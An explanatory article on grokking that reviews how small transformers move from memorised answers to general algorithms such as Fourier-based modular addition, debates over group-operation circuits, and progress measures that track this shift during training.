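# Grokking and whether neural networks outgrow their heuristics: from memorised answers to general algorithms during training

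## The question and the ideas it rests on

Grokking is a delayed change in how a neural network solves a task. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on examples it has not seen. After much more training on the same data, its accuracy on unseen examples rises because it has found a rule that covers them too. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect, in very small networks learning arithmetic. The word comes from the science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein, who used it to mean an understanding so thorough that the observer becomes part of the thing observed (Quanta Magazine, *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, 2024).

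The effect bears on a puzzle about sequence models, the family of networks that includes chatbots. A sequence model reads a string of symbols and predicts the next one. It can do this almost perfectly even when its predictions, taken together, imply a world that could not exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models chose a legal next turn nearly every time, but the map implied by their routes contained physically impossible streets.

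Grokking suggests a hopeful reading of such results. A network that seemed only to have memorised answers turned out to be partway to learning a general method. A sequence model with an incoherent representation of the world may also be only partway through learning, and might develop a coherent one with longer training or stronger pressure towards simplicity.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step so that the function gives better answers on a set of examples, the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, to check how well the network does on examples it was not trained on. A network that does well on its training data but badly on its test data has overfitted.

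The first grokking experiments used a small transformer, the same design that underlies ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and computes a score for every token that might come next. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If token i has the logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

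where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss then measures how bad the prediction was. In the usual version, cross-entropy, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers has a loss of about 4.6. One that gives the correct answer 99% has a loss of about 0.01.

Accuracy measures only whether the correct token got the highest score, so the loss can keep falling after accuracy on the training data reaches 100%. Training can therefore keep changing a network that already gets every training example right, and grokking happens during this period.

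At each step the training program works out, for every parameter, which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. Weight decay adds another move, which shrinks every parameter by a fixed fraction. For a single parameter w the whole step is

w ← w − η·g − η·λ·w

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w (most modern methods rescale it), η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. In most of their experiments Power and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 1, which takes a thousandth off every parameter at every step. At that rate a parameter that does nothing to lower the loss halves in about 700 steps. The parameters that stay large are the ones that the slope of the loss keeps pushing up. Their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is the parameter norm. Weight decay goes on pulling the norm down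 even when the loss has almost vanished, and for that reason it figures in many explanations of grokking.

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's parameters saved partway through training, which lets researchers examine the network as it was at that point. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that carries out one identifiable function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a piece of a larger graph, in which the nodes are the network's components and the edges are the flow of information between them. A network can have more than one circuit for the same task, and their contributions to the logits can add up.

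### The first observation

Nearly everything written on grokking since the 2022 experiments starts from them. They began with an accident. According to Quanta Magazine, a member of the team went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run, and the network, which had long since overfitted, suddenly became accurate on data it had never seen.

Power and colleagues trained neural networks on some of the entries in a table and tested whether they could fill in the rest. Each table showed the results of a binary operation, a rule that takes two items and returns a third, such as addition or division. Much of the arithmetic was modular, meaning that numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In division modulo 97, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after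 11, or that the symbols stood for numbers.

The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the 9,312 equations as training data. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols, which is ample room to store fewer than 5,000 answers. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The network appeared to be getting worse for much of that time, because its test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Standard practice would have been to stop the run soon after the loss began to rise.

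The wait also grew steeply as the data shrank. The team measured this on a different table, which combines rearrangements of five objects (the group S5). When the training data made up 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would multiply it by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed, and if anything fell.

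Retellings of these experiments tend to leave out the role of weight decay. On the S5 table, it helped more than anything else the team tried, and the network needed less than half as much data with it as with most of the alternatives. But the team ran the famous division experiment without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can come.

The change also does not always happen. The long delay was typical only when the amount of training data was close to the smallest that worked. With more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

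Later work has shown that the delay is largely a product of how training is set up. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained more than a thousand tiny networks under different settings. As weight decay increased across runs, the outcome changed from lasting overfitting to late generalisation, then to immediate generalisation, and finally to no learning at all. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds grokking on addition modulo 97 only within a narrow range of such settings. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the full sequence (early overfitting, a long spell of poor generalisation, then arbitrarily small error) occurs even in ridge regression, a classical way of fitting a linear formula to data. They also proved that the right settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. The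 important event for sequence models comes at the end of the delay, when one way of solving the task replaces another.

### Three ways of getting an answer right

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to illustrate those ways of solving a task. The numbers run from 0 to 6, and counting returns to 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2. Suppose a network trains on 30 of the 49 possible pairs and is tested on the other 19.

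A memorising solution stores each of the 30 training answers, like a table, and gets them all right. The table has no entries for the 19 test pairs, where a guess is right about one time in seven.

A heuristic is a rule that is right on many cases, including unseen ones of the usual kind, but not on all. One example is "the answer is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd". This is true of ordinary addition, so it works for the 28 pairs whose total stays below 7. It fails for the 21 pairs that wrap around, because subtracting 7 turns odd into even and even into odd. It also determines only whether the answer is odd or even, so a network would need other partial rules alongside it. Adding the rule "reverse the result if both numbers are above 3" fixes nine of the 21 failures and leaves twelve, and further patches would leave fewer.

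A general algorithm gives the right answer on every input of the task. Here it is "add the numbers, and subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more". (Networks that grok modular addition use a less familiar method, built on sines and cosines.)

In a simple enough network, the difference between memorising and using a general algorithm is visible in the weights. Pearce and colleagues trained one network on strings of 30 1s and 0s to predict whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were noise. While the network was memorising its 1,200 training strings, it had large weights spread over all 30 digits. By the time it classified every test string correctly, the weights on the 27 noise digits had shrunk to almost nothing.

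Real networks also contain patchworks of heuristics. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, analyses a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. One of the transformer's rules is roughly that if a piece lands on square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This is often true, and when it isn't, other rules in later layers usually outweigh it.

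Memorising shows up at once in a test score, but a heuristic may score as well as a general algorithm. Suppose that all the pairs, in training and test alike, used only the numbers 0 to 3. No total would pass 6, so the rule about odd numbers would never fail. It would fail only out of distribution, on inputs unlike those the network trained on, such as 5 + 4. This is a problem for the hope that grokking will fix sequence models, because a network that is about to grok is still failing its test, while the sequence models in the puzzle already pass theirs.

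### What it means for a world model to be coherent

An implicit world model is the set of states and transitions that a sequence model's predictions or internal activity imply. Researchers have to infer it, and the predictions can imply a different world model from the internal activity. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside one of the taxi models whose routes had implied an impossible map.

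To judge whether such a picture is coherent, we need to know when two different histories amount to the same situation. Vafa and colleagues borrow their criterion from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about machines with a finite number of states. Under this criterion, two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both, and to different states otherwise.

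An imaginary town has three junctions, A, B and C, in a row from west to east. A one-way street runs from A to B, and a two-way street joins B and C. Every drive starts at A.

The drives "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so the same continuations must be possible after each. Either driver can then go "east, west", but neither can go "east, east". A model that allows "east, east" after the longer drive but forbids it after the shorter one in effect represents B as two junctions. Vafa and colleagues count this as an error of compression.

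A driver still at A and a driver who has reached B each have only one legal move, east, so the next turn can't be used to tell them apart. The turn after that can, because "east, east" is possible from A but not from B. A model that treats these two drivers alike has merged two separate junctions, which is an error of distinction. A coherent world model makes neither error, because it treats two histories alike exactly when they lead to the same state.

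The comparison of A with B also shows how a high score on next-token prediction can mislead. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole world behind the data if, after every history, it gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. A model that is only nearly right may not have done so. They illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, columns are so rarely full that a model with no information about the game, which ignores the board and picks a column at random, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

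Applying the definition in practice requires a probability threshold, because real models give every token some probability, so a strict reading would count every continuation as allowed. In the taxi tests, Vafa and colleagues accepted a continuation only if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

### From grokking to coherent world models

Some writers have linked grokking to better world models, mostly with care. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that many more training steps can move a model from memorisation to understanding without new data, which would help because high-quality human text is running short. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) likens grokking to a shift from patch solutions, which work on familiar data, to rule-like solutions that also work in new conditions. It presents this comparison as an idealised illustration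 and notes that nobody knows whether grokking is universal in natural data. In the most direct proposal, a reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests training a narrower network on a smaller and more varied set of games to see whether grokking would replace the bag of heuristics with an algorithm.

All of these rest on an argument with five premises. If all five hold for a given model, its incoherent solution will disappear with enough training. The following sections test the premises in order.

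1. After fitting its data, a network can replace its solution with a general algorithm. A late rise in test accuracy is weak evidence for this, since a better set of heuristics would raise accuracy too. The premise needs someone to open the network, find a circuit that works out the answer for every input, and show that the memorised answers no longer do the work.

2. A lasting pressure towards simpler solutions drives the replacement. Once the training data fit, the loss has little left to say about which solution is better. Something else has to go on favouring one over another, and it has to favour the general one. Weight decay is the obvious candidate, but the division run of 2022 did without it. Either some other pressure was at work there, or the premise is wrong about that run.

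3. Heuristics are replaceable in the way memorised tables are. There is an immediate reason for doubt. A table grows with every example it stores, whereas the rule about odd numbers stays the same size however many pairs it covers, so a pressure that clears away bulky tables might leave compact heuristics alone. The network must also be able to run the general algorithm in the first place. Another commenter on the Othello post was not sure that it could, because a transformer cannot use its finished picture of the board after one move when it works out the board after the next. If this premise fails, grokking is real but beside the point.

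4. The data, objective and budget of sequence models let that pressure act. Grokking experiments go over a few thousand examples again and again. Barez and colleagues point out that the pretraining of language models differs in the size of the dataset, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown the numerical findings to carry over. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed up to then, though Pearce and colleagues mention cases with images, text and tables under particular settings. The objective matters too. If two states share nearly all their continuations, confusing them costs a model very little loss, and training has little reason to separate them. Failure here would be the easiest to remedy, since developers choose the data,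 the objective and the budget themselves.

5. The general solution lasts once reached. This is less safe than it sounds. Pearce and colleagues show a small network, without weight decay, that began to generalise and then went over to memorising, and they found settings under which a network generalises, memorises and then generalises again. For the hope to come true, whatever brings a model to the general solution must also keep it there while training continues.

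## What a general algorithm looks like inside a network

To test the first premise, we need to know what a general algorithm looks like when it consists of weights instead of code. The best-known example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs as training data. The network fitted those pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes over them. They then reverse-engineered the trained network.

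### Addition as rotation

Adding five hours on a clock means turning the hour hand through five-twelfths of a circle, and any sum past twelve wraps around automatically. The network uses a version of this method with 113 positions on the dial.

The network starts by placing each input on a circle. A transformer represents every token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Here the embedding of a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, which is how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. The network uses several frequencies, so each number has a place on several circles.

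The middle of the network then combines the two rotations. It never measures an angle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from products of the coordinates it already has:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another, can produce these products because it multiplies that information by weights that depend on the input. Adding up inputs with fixed weights can't produce them. Two of the network's four attention units form such products, and a layer of 512 simple units called neurons completes the step.

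The last weights score every candidate answer c by turning the sum back through c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The result is a cosine that equals 1 if c is the right answer and is less than 1 otherwise. The logit of c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies the network uses.

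Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 wraps around to 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The two identities give (0.62, 0.78) for the sum, which are the coordinates of 1. The candidate answers then score as follows.

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
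| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score fairly close to it. With all three (there are only three, because k and 7 − k give the same cosines), the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and cancel everywhere else. The extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, because the possible answers are closer together on the circle. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

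### The evidence for it

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a non-negligible size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of five cosines, one for each of these frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the activity.

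A good fit could still be a by-product of some other mechanism, so the team also ran ablations, removing or overwriting parts of the network and measuring the effect. Overwriting the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. When the team removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. The loss was already tiny (about 0.00000024), so the improvement had no practical value, but it means that the rest of the network's output was slight noise. Finally, the team erased the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five sines and five cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

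### How uniform is the solution?

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. Each network learned the same method but used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the set was different each time. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

Other networks seem to vary in the method itself. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the clock and described a second one, the pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. A pizza network also places its inputs on circles, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires no multiplication. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. The score for candidate c becomes

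|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The new factor at the front is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1 it is 0.62, so the right answer now scores 0.62 instead of 1. If the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, the midpoint falls close to the centre and noise obscures its direction, so a single pizza circle fails on a predictable set of pairs. When Zhong and colleagues cut one of these networks down to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six. Adding circles helps because pairs that are opposite on one circle are close together on another.

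Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock algorithm, while those whose attention weights the team had fixed in advance tended to use the pizza algorithm. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by the team's strict criterion, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve and still got every unseen pair right. Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks work for later study.

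Later work disputes that the clock and the pizza are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. In both, the signals entering the neurons at a given frequency formed the same flat disc, which is what adding the two points produces. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the same two networks share an algorithm. Each group of neurons favours answers at a regular spacing (about every fourth number, for one group), and the right answer is the only one that every group favours. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8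 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If these papers are right, the middle step in the account by Nanda and colleagues needs correcting, but every version still has the circles at the input and the summed cosines at the output.

### The argument over permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of items with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which Power and colleagues had already used. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm that works for every finite group. It assigns each item a matrix (a square grid of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of the item they combine to make. It then compares the result with every candidate answer c,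 using a sum that is largest when c is correct. The Fourier algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). In a network trained on S5, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and deleting the rest did not change the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into blocks called cosets, such as those that put object 5 first. A typical neuron fires when the product is certainly not in its block, and enough of these exclusions leave one answer. In 126 of 128 networks, removing every neuron without this pattern left the accuracy unchanged. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a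 rearrangement is odd or even.

Ablations supported both teams' accounts, so ablations alone cannot prove that an account is right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly resolved the disagreement by finding a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices act by shuffling a small fixed set of vectors, and the neurons' weights come from that set. Both the matrices and the cosets follow from this structure. They also set a harder test, which was whether an explanation of a network could be used to prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time that checking every input took. For roughly half it guaranteed nothing, although those networks were just as accurate. The coset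 account alone gave no useful guarantee for any of the hundred. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results still appeared to support that account.

Many of the networks that the explanation did not fit had a higher loss and a larger parameter norm than the rest, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Researchers can therefore describe a good general solution in this setting, but they cannot say that every network with a perfect score has found it.

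### Tables with less structure

Circles and matrices work because the tables come from groups. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what happens without that structure. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column, like a sudoku without the boxes. The addition table modulo 97 is a Latin square, but most Latin squares follow no such rule.

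Gu and colleagues studied an idealised end point of training. They took the networks that fit the visible cells of a table with a fixed margin between the right answer and the next best, kept those with the smallest parameter norm, and asked whether all of these also get the hidden cells right. For tables of abelian groups, in which the order of the two inputs makes no difference, they proved that even the worst of these networks approaches perfect accuracy as the table grows, whatever fixed fraction of the cells is visible. In a random Latin square, the visible cells barely constrain the hidden ones, so the chance that any learner reaches a fixed accuracy on the hidden cells shrinks to zero as the table grows.

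Their experiments separate whether a table has structure from whether it looks structured. The team shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table modulo 97. Written as a polynomial, one of the resulting tables has 9,118 terms and looks like noise. In all 30 runs on ten such tables, the network memorised and then generalised, with a median accuracy of 100%. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so shuffling the names makes no difference to it. The 24 control runs used Latin squares assembled at random, which contain no general algorithm for a network to learn, however long it trains. These networks also fitted their training cells, but their accuracy on the rest ended below 0.14%, worse than the 1% expected from guessing. A symbol already seen in a row is always wrong elsewhere in that row, so reusing familiar answers does worse than chance.

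### What a network can represent

Networks may fail to learn even a task with a clear rule, as those of Power and colleagues did with x³ + xy² + y. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) sorts such formulas into those that networks learn easily, those that take much data and time, and those they don't learn at all. Formulas that reduce to a single addition or multiplication tend to be easy. For example, ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks treat it much like multiplication. Multiplication modulo a prime can itself be reduced to addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents.

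Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, built a network simple enough that they could work out before training which formulas it can express. It receives its inputs, a and b, as points on a circle, and each neuron raises a weighted sum of them to a fixed power k. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the output can contain only k + 1 particular waves, however many neurons the network has. So for small whole numbers m and n, the network can represent ma + nb only if m + n = k. With k = 3, for example, it can compute a + 2b but not a + b. This rule correctly predicted the outcome of 584 of 585 training runs, and the one exception matched the prediction after longer training. None of the runs showed grokking. The network either learned a formula almost at once or stayed at chance, even on its training data.

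An ordinary network memorised all 39 of the same tasks. It grokked the formulas with products and squares, which the restricted network could not express, after delays of 3,700 to 7,500 steps. Kam and colleagues then explored the range between these two extremes by adding a narrow layer to an ordinary network, varying its width, and training the network on modular addition. With a width of 1 or 2, the network could not fit the training data. With a width of 4 or 8, it memorised the data but did not generalise within 50,000 steps. From a width of 16 upwards it grokked, and the delay shortened as the layer widened.

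A network may not learn a general algorithm through training even if it is capable of running one. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes a network whose weights are set by hand to solve formulas that standard networks fail to learn.

### A general algorithm or a very good heuristic?

The identities behind the Fourier algorithm hold for every a and b, including the 70% of pairs left out of training, whereas the rule about odd numbers fails whenever a sum wraps around. Because 113 is prime, cos(w(a + b − c)) reaches 1 only at the right answer, whichever frequency the network uses. One circle would therefore be enough if the network computed it exactly. Real networks compute it approximately, and the other circles widen the gap between the right answer and the next-best answer so that small errors can't close it. Researchers can check whether the gap is wide enough everywhere, since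 there are only 12,769 possible inputs modulo 113.

A general solution can consist of parts that would each fail alone. A single circle in the pizza network is a heuristic, since it is right on many pairs of numbers but fails on those that lie nearly opposite each other. Six circles together make no mistakes, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle cannot be opposite on all of them. Finding heuristics inside a network therefore does not prove that the whole is only a patchwork. Whether the solution is general depends on whether the parts make up for one another's errors on every input or only on the usual ones.

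The possible inputs for modular addition are few enough to list, and the network has no token for 114, so it cannot be given anything outside that list. A model of taxi routes or chess games can be given more sequences of moves than anyone could list. To call such a model's solution general, researchers would need a reason why its method must also work on untested cases, as the trigonometric identities provide for modular addition.

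## Progress measures: watching the algorithm form

Once researchers know what the finished algorithm looks like, they can look for it in checkpoints saved while the network still failed its test. They do this with progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that change smoothly before its behaviour changes abruptly.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), where they gave networks a search problem. The input might be a string of 50 bits, labelled by whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. Nothing in the data marks which three. There are 19,600 possible trios, and a guess with two of the three bits right still does no better than chance. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly, as if the network had been trying trios at random until it found the right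 one.

Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt this. A blind search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but none of a million runs did. The time a network needed also depended mostly on its starting weights and little on which examples it saw. For some simple networks, the team proved that the slope of the loss at the start of training differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others, so training can strengthen the relevant ones little by little. This progress was visible in the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value, which grew gradually while the loss stayed flat.

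Most of these networks received fresh examples at every step, so they had nothing to memorise. In grokking, a network must lose its memorised solution as well as gain a general one, so a useful set of measures has to track both.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from the algorithm they had found for addition modulo 113. To compute either one, they first write the network's logits for all 12,769 input pairs as a sum of waves.

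Restricted loss is the loss that remains after deleting every wave except those in a + b at the five key frequencies (plus a constant). It measures how well the network would do with the Fourier algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so if a network relies on memorisation, removing five should barely raise its loss.

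Idealised networks would score as follows, where 4.7 is the loss from an even guess.

| What the network contains | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers only | about 4.7 | near 0 | high |
| Both solutions | low | low | depends on which is stronger |
| Fourier algorithm only | near 0 | 4.7 or more | near 0 |

The training loss is low in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

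The team also tracked two simpler quantities. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures how unevenly the network's weights are distributed across the frequencies. It is 0 if the distribution is equal and close to 1 if a few frequencies account for nearly all of the weight. The sum of squared weights, or the squared parameter norm, shows the effect of weight decay.

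### Three phases of one run

The main run lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes over the training data. Nanda and colleagues divided the part that matters into three phases.

During memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400), training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. Restricted loss and test loss stay high, and the Gini coefficient hardly changes.

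During circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400), the training and test losses stay flat, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network's answers on its training pairs increasingly depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss begins to fall, and so does the sum of squared weights.

During cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), test loss suddenly drops and test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Restricted loss keeps falling, while excluded loss levels off. The sum of squared weights sharply decreases and the Gini coefficient sharply increases, because the network is removing what it had stored outside the key frequencies.

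Accuracy jumps after the general circuit has formed, while the network is removing the memorised answers. The network contains both solutions for thousands of epochs. The phases overlap somewhat. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, so the circuit must still be improving.

A gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden change in its answers. Suppose that on some unseen pair the Fourier circuit adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, while leftovers from memorising add 8 to the logit of a wrong one, so the network gets the pair wrong. If weight decay shrinks the 8 to 2, the network gets the pair right, even if the Fourier circuit hasn't changed, and the loss (counting only these two answers) falls from about 3 to about 0.05. If the leftovers shrink at a similar rate on most unseen pairs, most of the answers will become correct at around the same time.

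For modular addition, this is the evidence the first premise needed. A general circuit forms inside a network that has already fitted its training data, and by the end of training the memorised answers are no longer enough even for the pairs the network trained on. A poor test score therefore does not prove that a network lacks a general circuit, though a long flat stretch in the score does not show that one is forming either. The test scores of the networks trained on random Latin squares stayed flat because there was no algorithm to find.

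### Why these measures give little warning

Researchers need the key frequencies to compute restricted loss. These differ from run to run, even on the same task, and are read off the finished network, so restricted loss at earlier checkpoints can be calculated only after the run ends. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, took a lot of manual work, and cannot predict when the jump will come. More generally, according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. This includes the evidence for the local learning coefficient, which measures the shape of the loss around a network's parameters and does not require a finished algorithm.

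Progress measures can also start to change only shortly before test loss falls. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted the older measures to a task in which the network judges whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, although one run took more than 9,000 epochs to generalise after fitting its training data. The distance the weights moved levelled off early in training and gave no useful signal.

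Lin and Wang found signs of hidden progress by briefly raising or lowering a network's weight decay during the plateau and recording how much sooner or later it generalised. Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change had no consistent effect. From about epoch 5,000 in the same run, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases brought generalisation forward by more and larger decreases delayed it by more. These late changes also hardly affected which solution the network reached. The method can't give advance warning, because it requires waiting for each copy to generalise, but the results suggest that a network's solution may be settled long before its test score improves.

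### Detectors that do not need the finished algorithm

Some measures require less knowledge of the solution. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tracks how much of a network's hidden-layer activity depends only on the sum a + b. The measure requires knowing that the sum matters, but not which frequencies the network will use.

Other measures look for a change in the geometry of the network's activity. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 1. A network that works out sums should have similar internal activity for both pairs, whereas one that looks up stored answers has no reason to. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, turned this into a ratio. All pairs with the same answer form a group, and

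ILDR = (mean squared distance between the centres of the groups) / (mean squared distance of pairs from the centre of their own group)

Golwala computed this just before the output layer, on pairs left out of training, and raised a flag when it passed 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with an average of 950. The size of the weights crossed its own threshold about 450 steps too late. In a single run on the S5 table, the flag came 14,800 steps early in a wait of 20,200 steps.

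The flag is a poor guide to when generalisation happens, though. In another set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%. In a run trained on 40% of the table, the flag came 500 steps after generalisation. Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth when the flag appeared, which delayed generalisation from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average. But Golwala didn't test the same cut at any other time, so the delay is better evidence about weight decay than about the flag.

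Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, proposed something simpler still, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

MED = (1/p) · Σ_i ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

where φ(i) is the embedding of the number i and p is the modulus. For four different moduli, this distance rose and fell together with test loss. That makes it a convenient substitute for a test set but gives no advance notice. Weight decay could also lower it just by shrinking all the embeddings. In deeper transformers it went on falling while test accuracy swung up and down. Nor does it reveal how far accuracy will rise. When the team kept a large square block of the addition table modulo 97 out of the training data, test accuracy never got above 57.3%.

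False alarms are a more serious problem. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions, on a scale from 0 (all in one direction) to 1 (perfectly even). With all ten random seeds, this measure fell below 0.609 an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised. But the same collapse happened in simpler networks without attention, which never generalised.

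Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, used no test data. They tracked the probabilities a network gave to the right answers on 100 training examples, and raised an alarm when those probabilities stopped changing in a regular way. The alarm flagged four of five runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also flagged six of twelve runs that did not. With another set of random seeds, the same rule flagged none of the runs that grokked.

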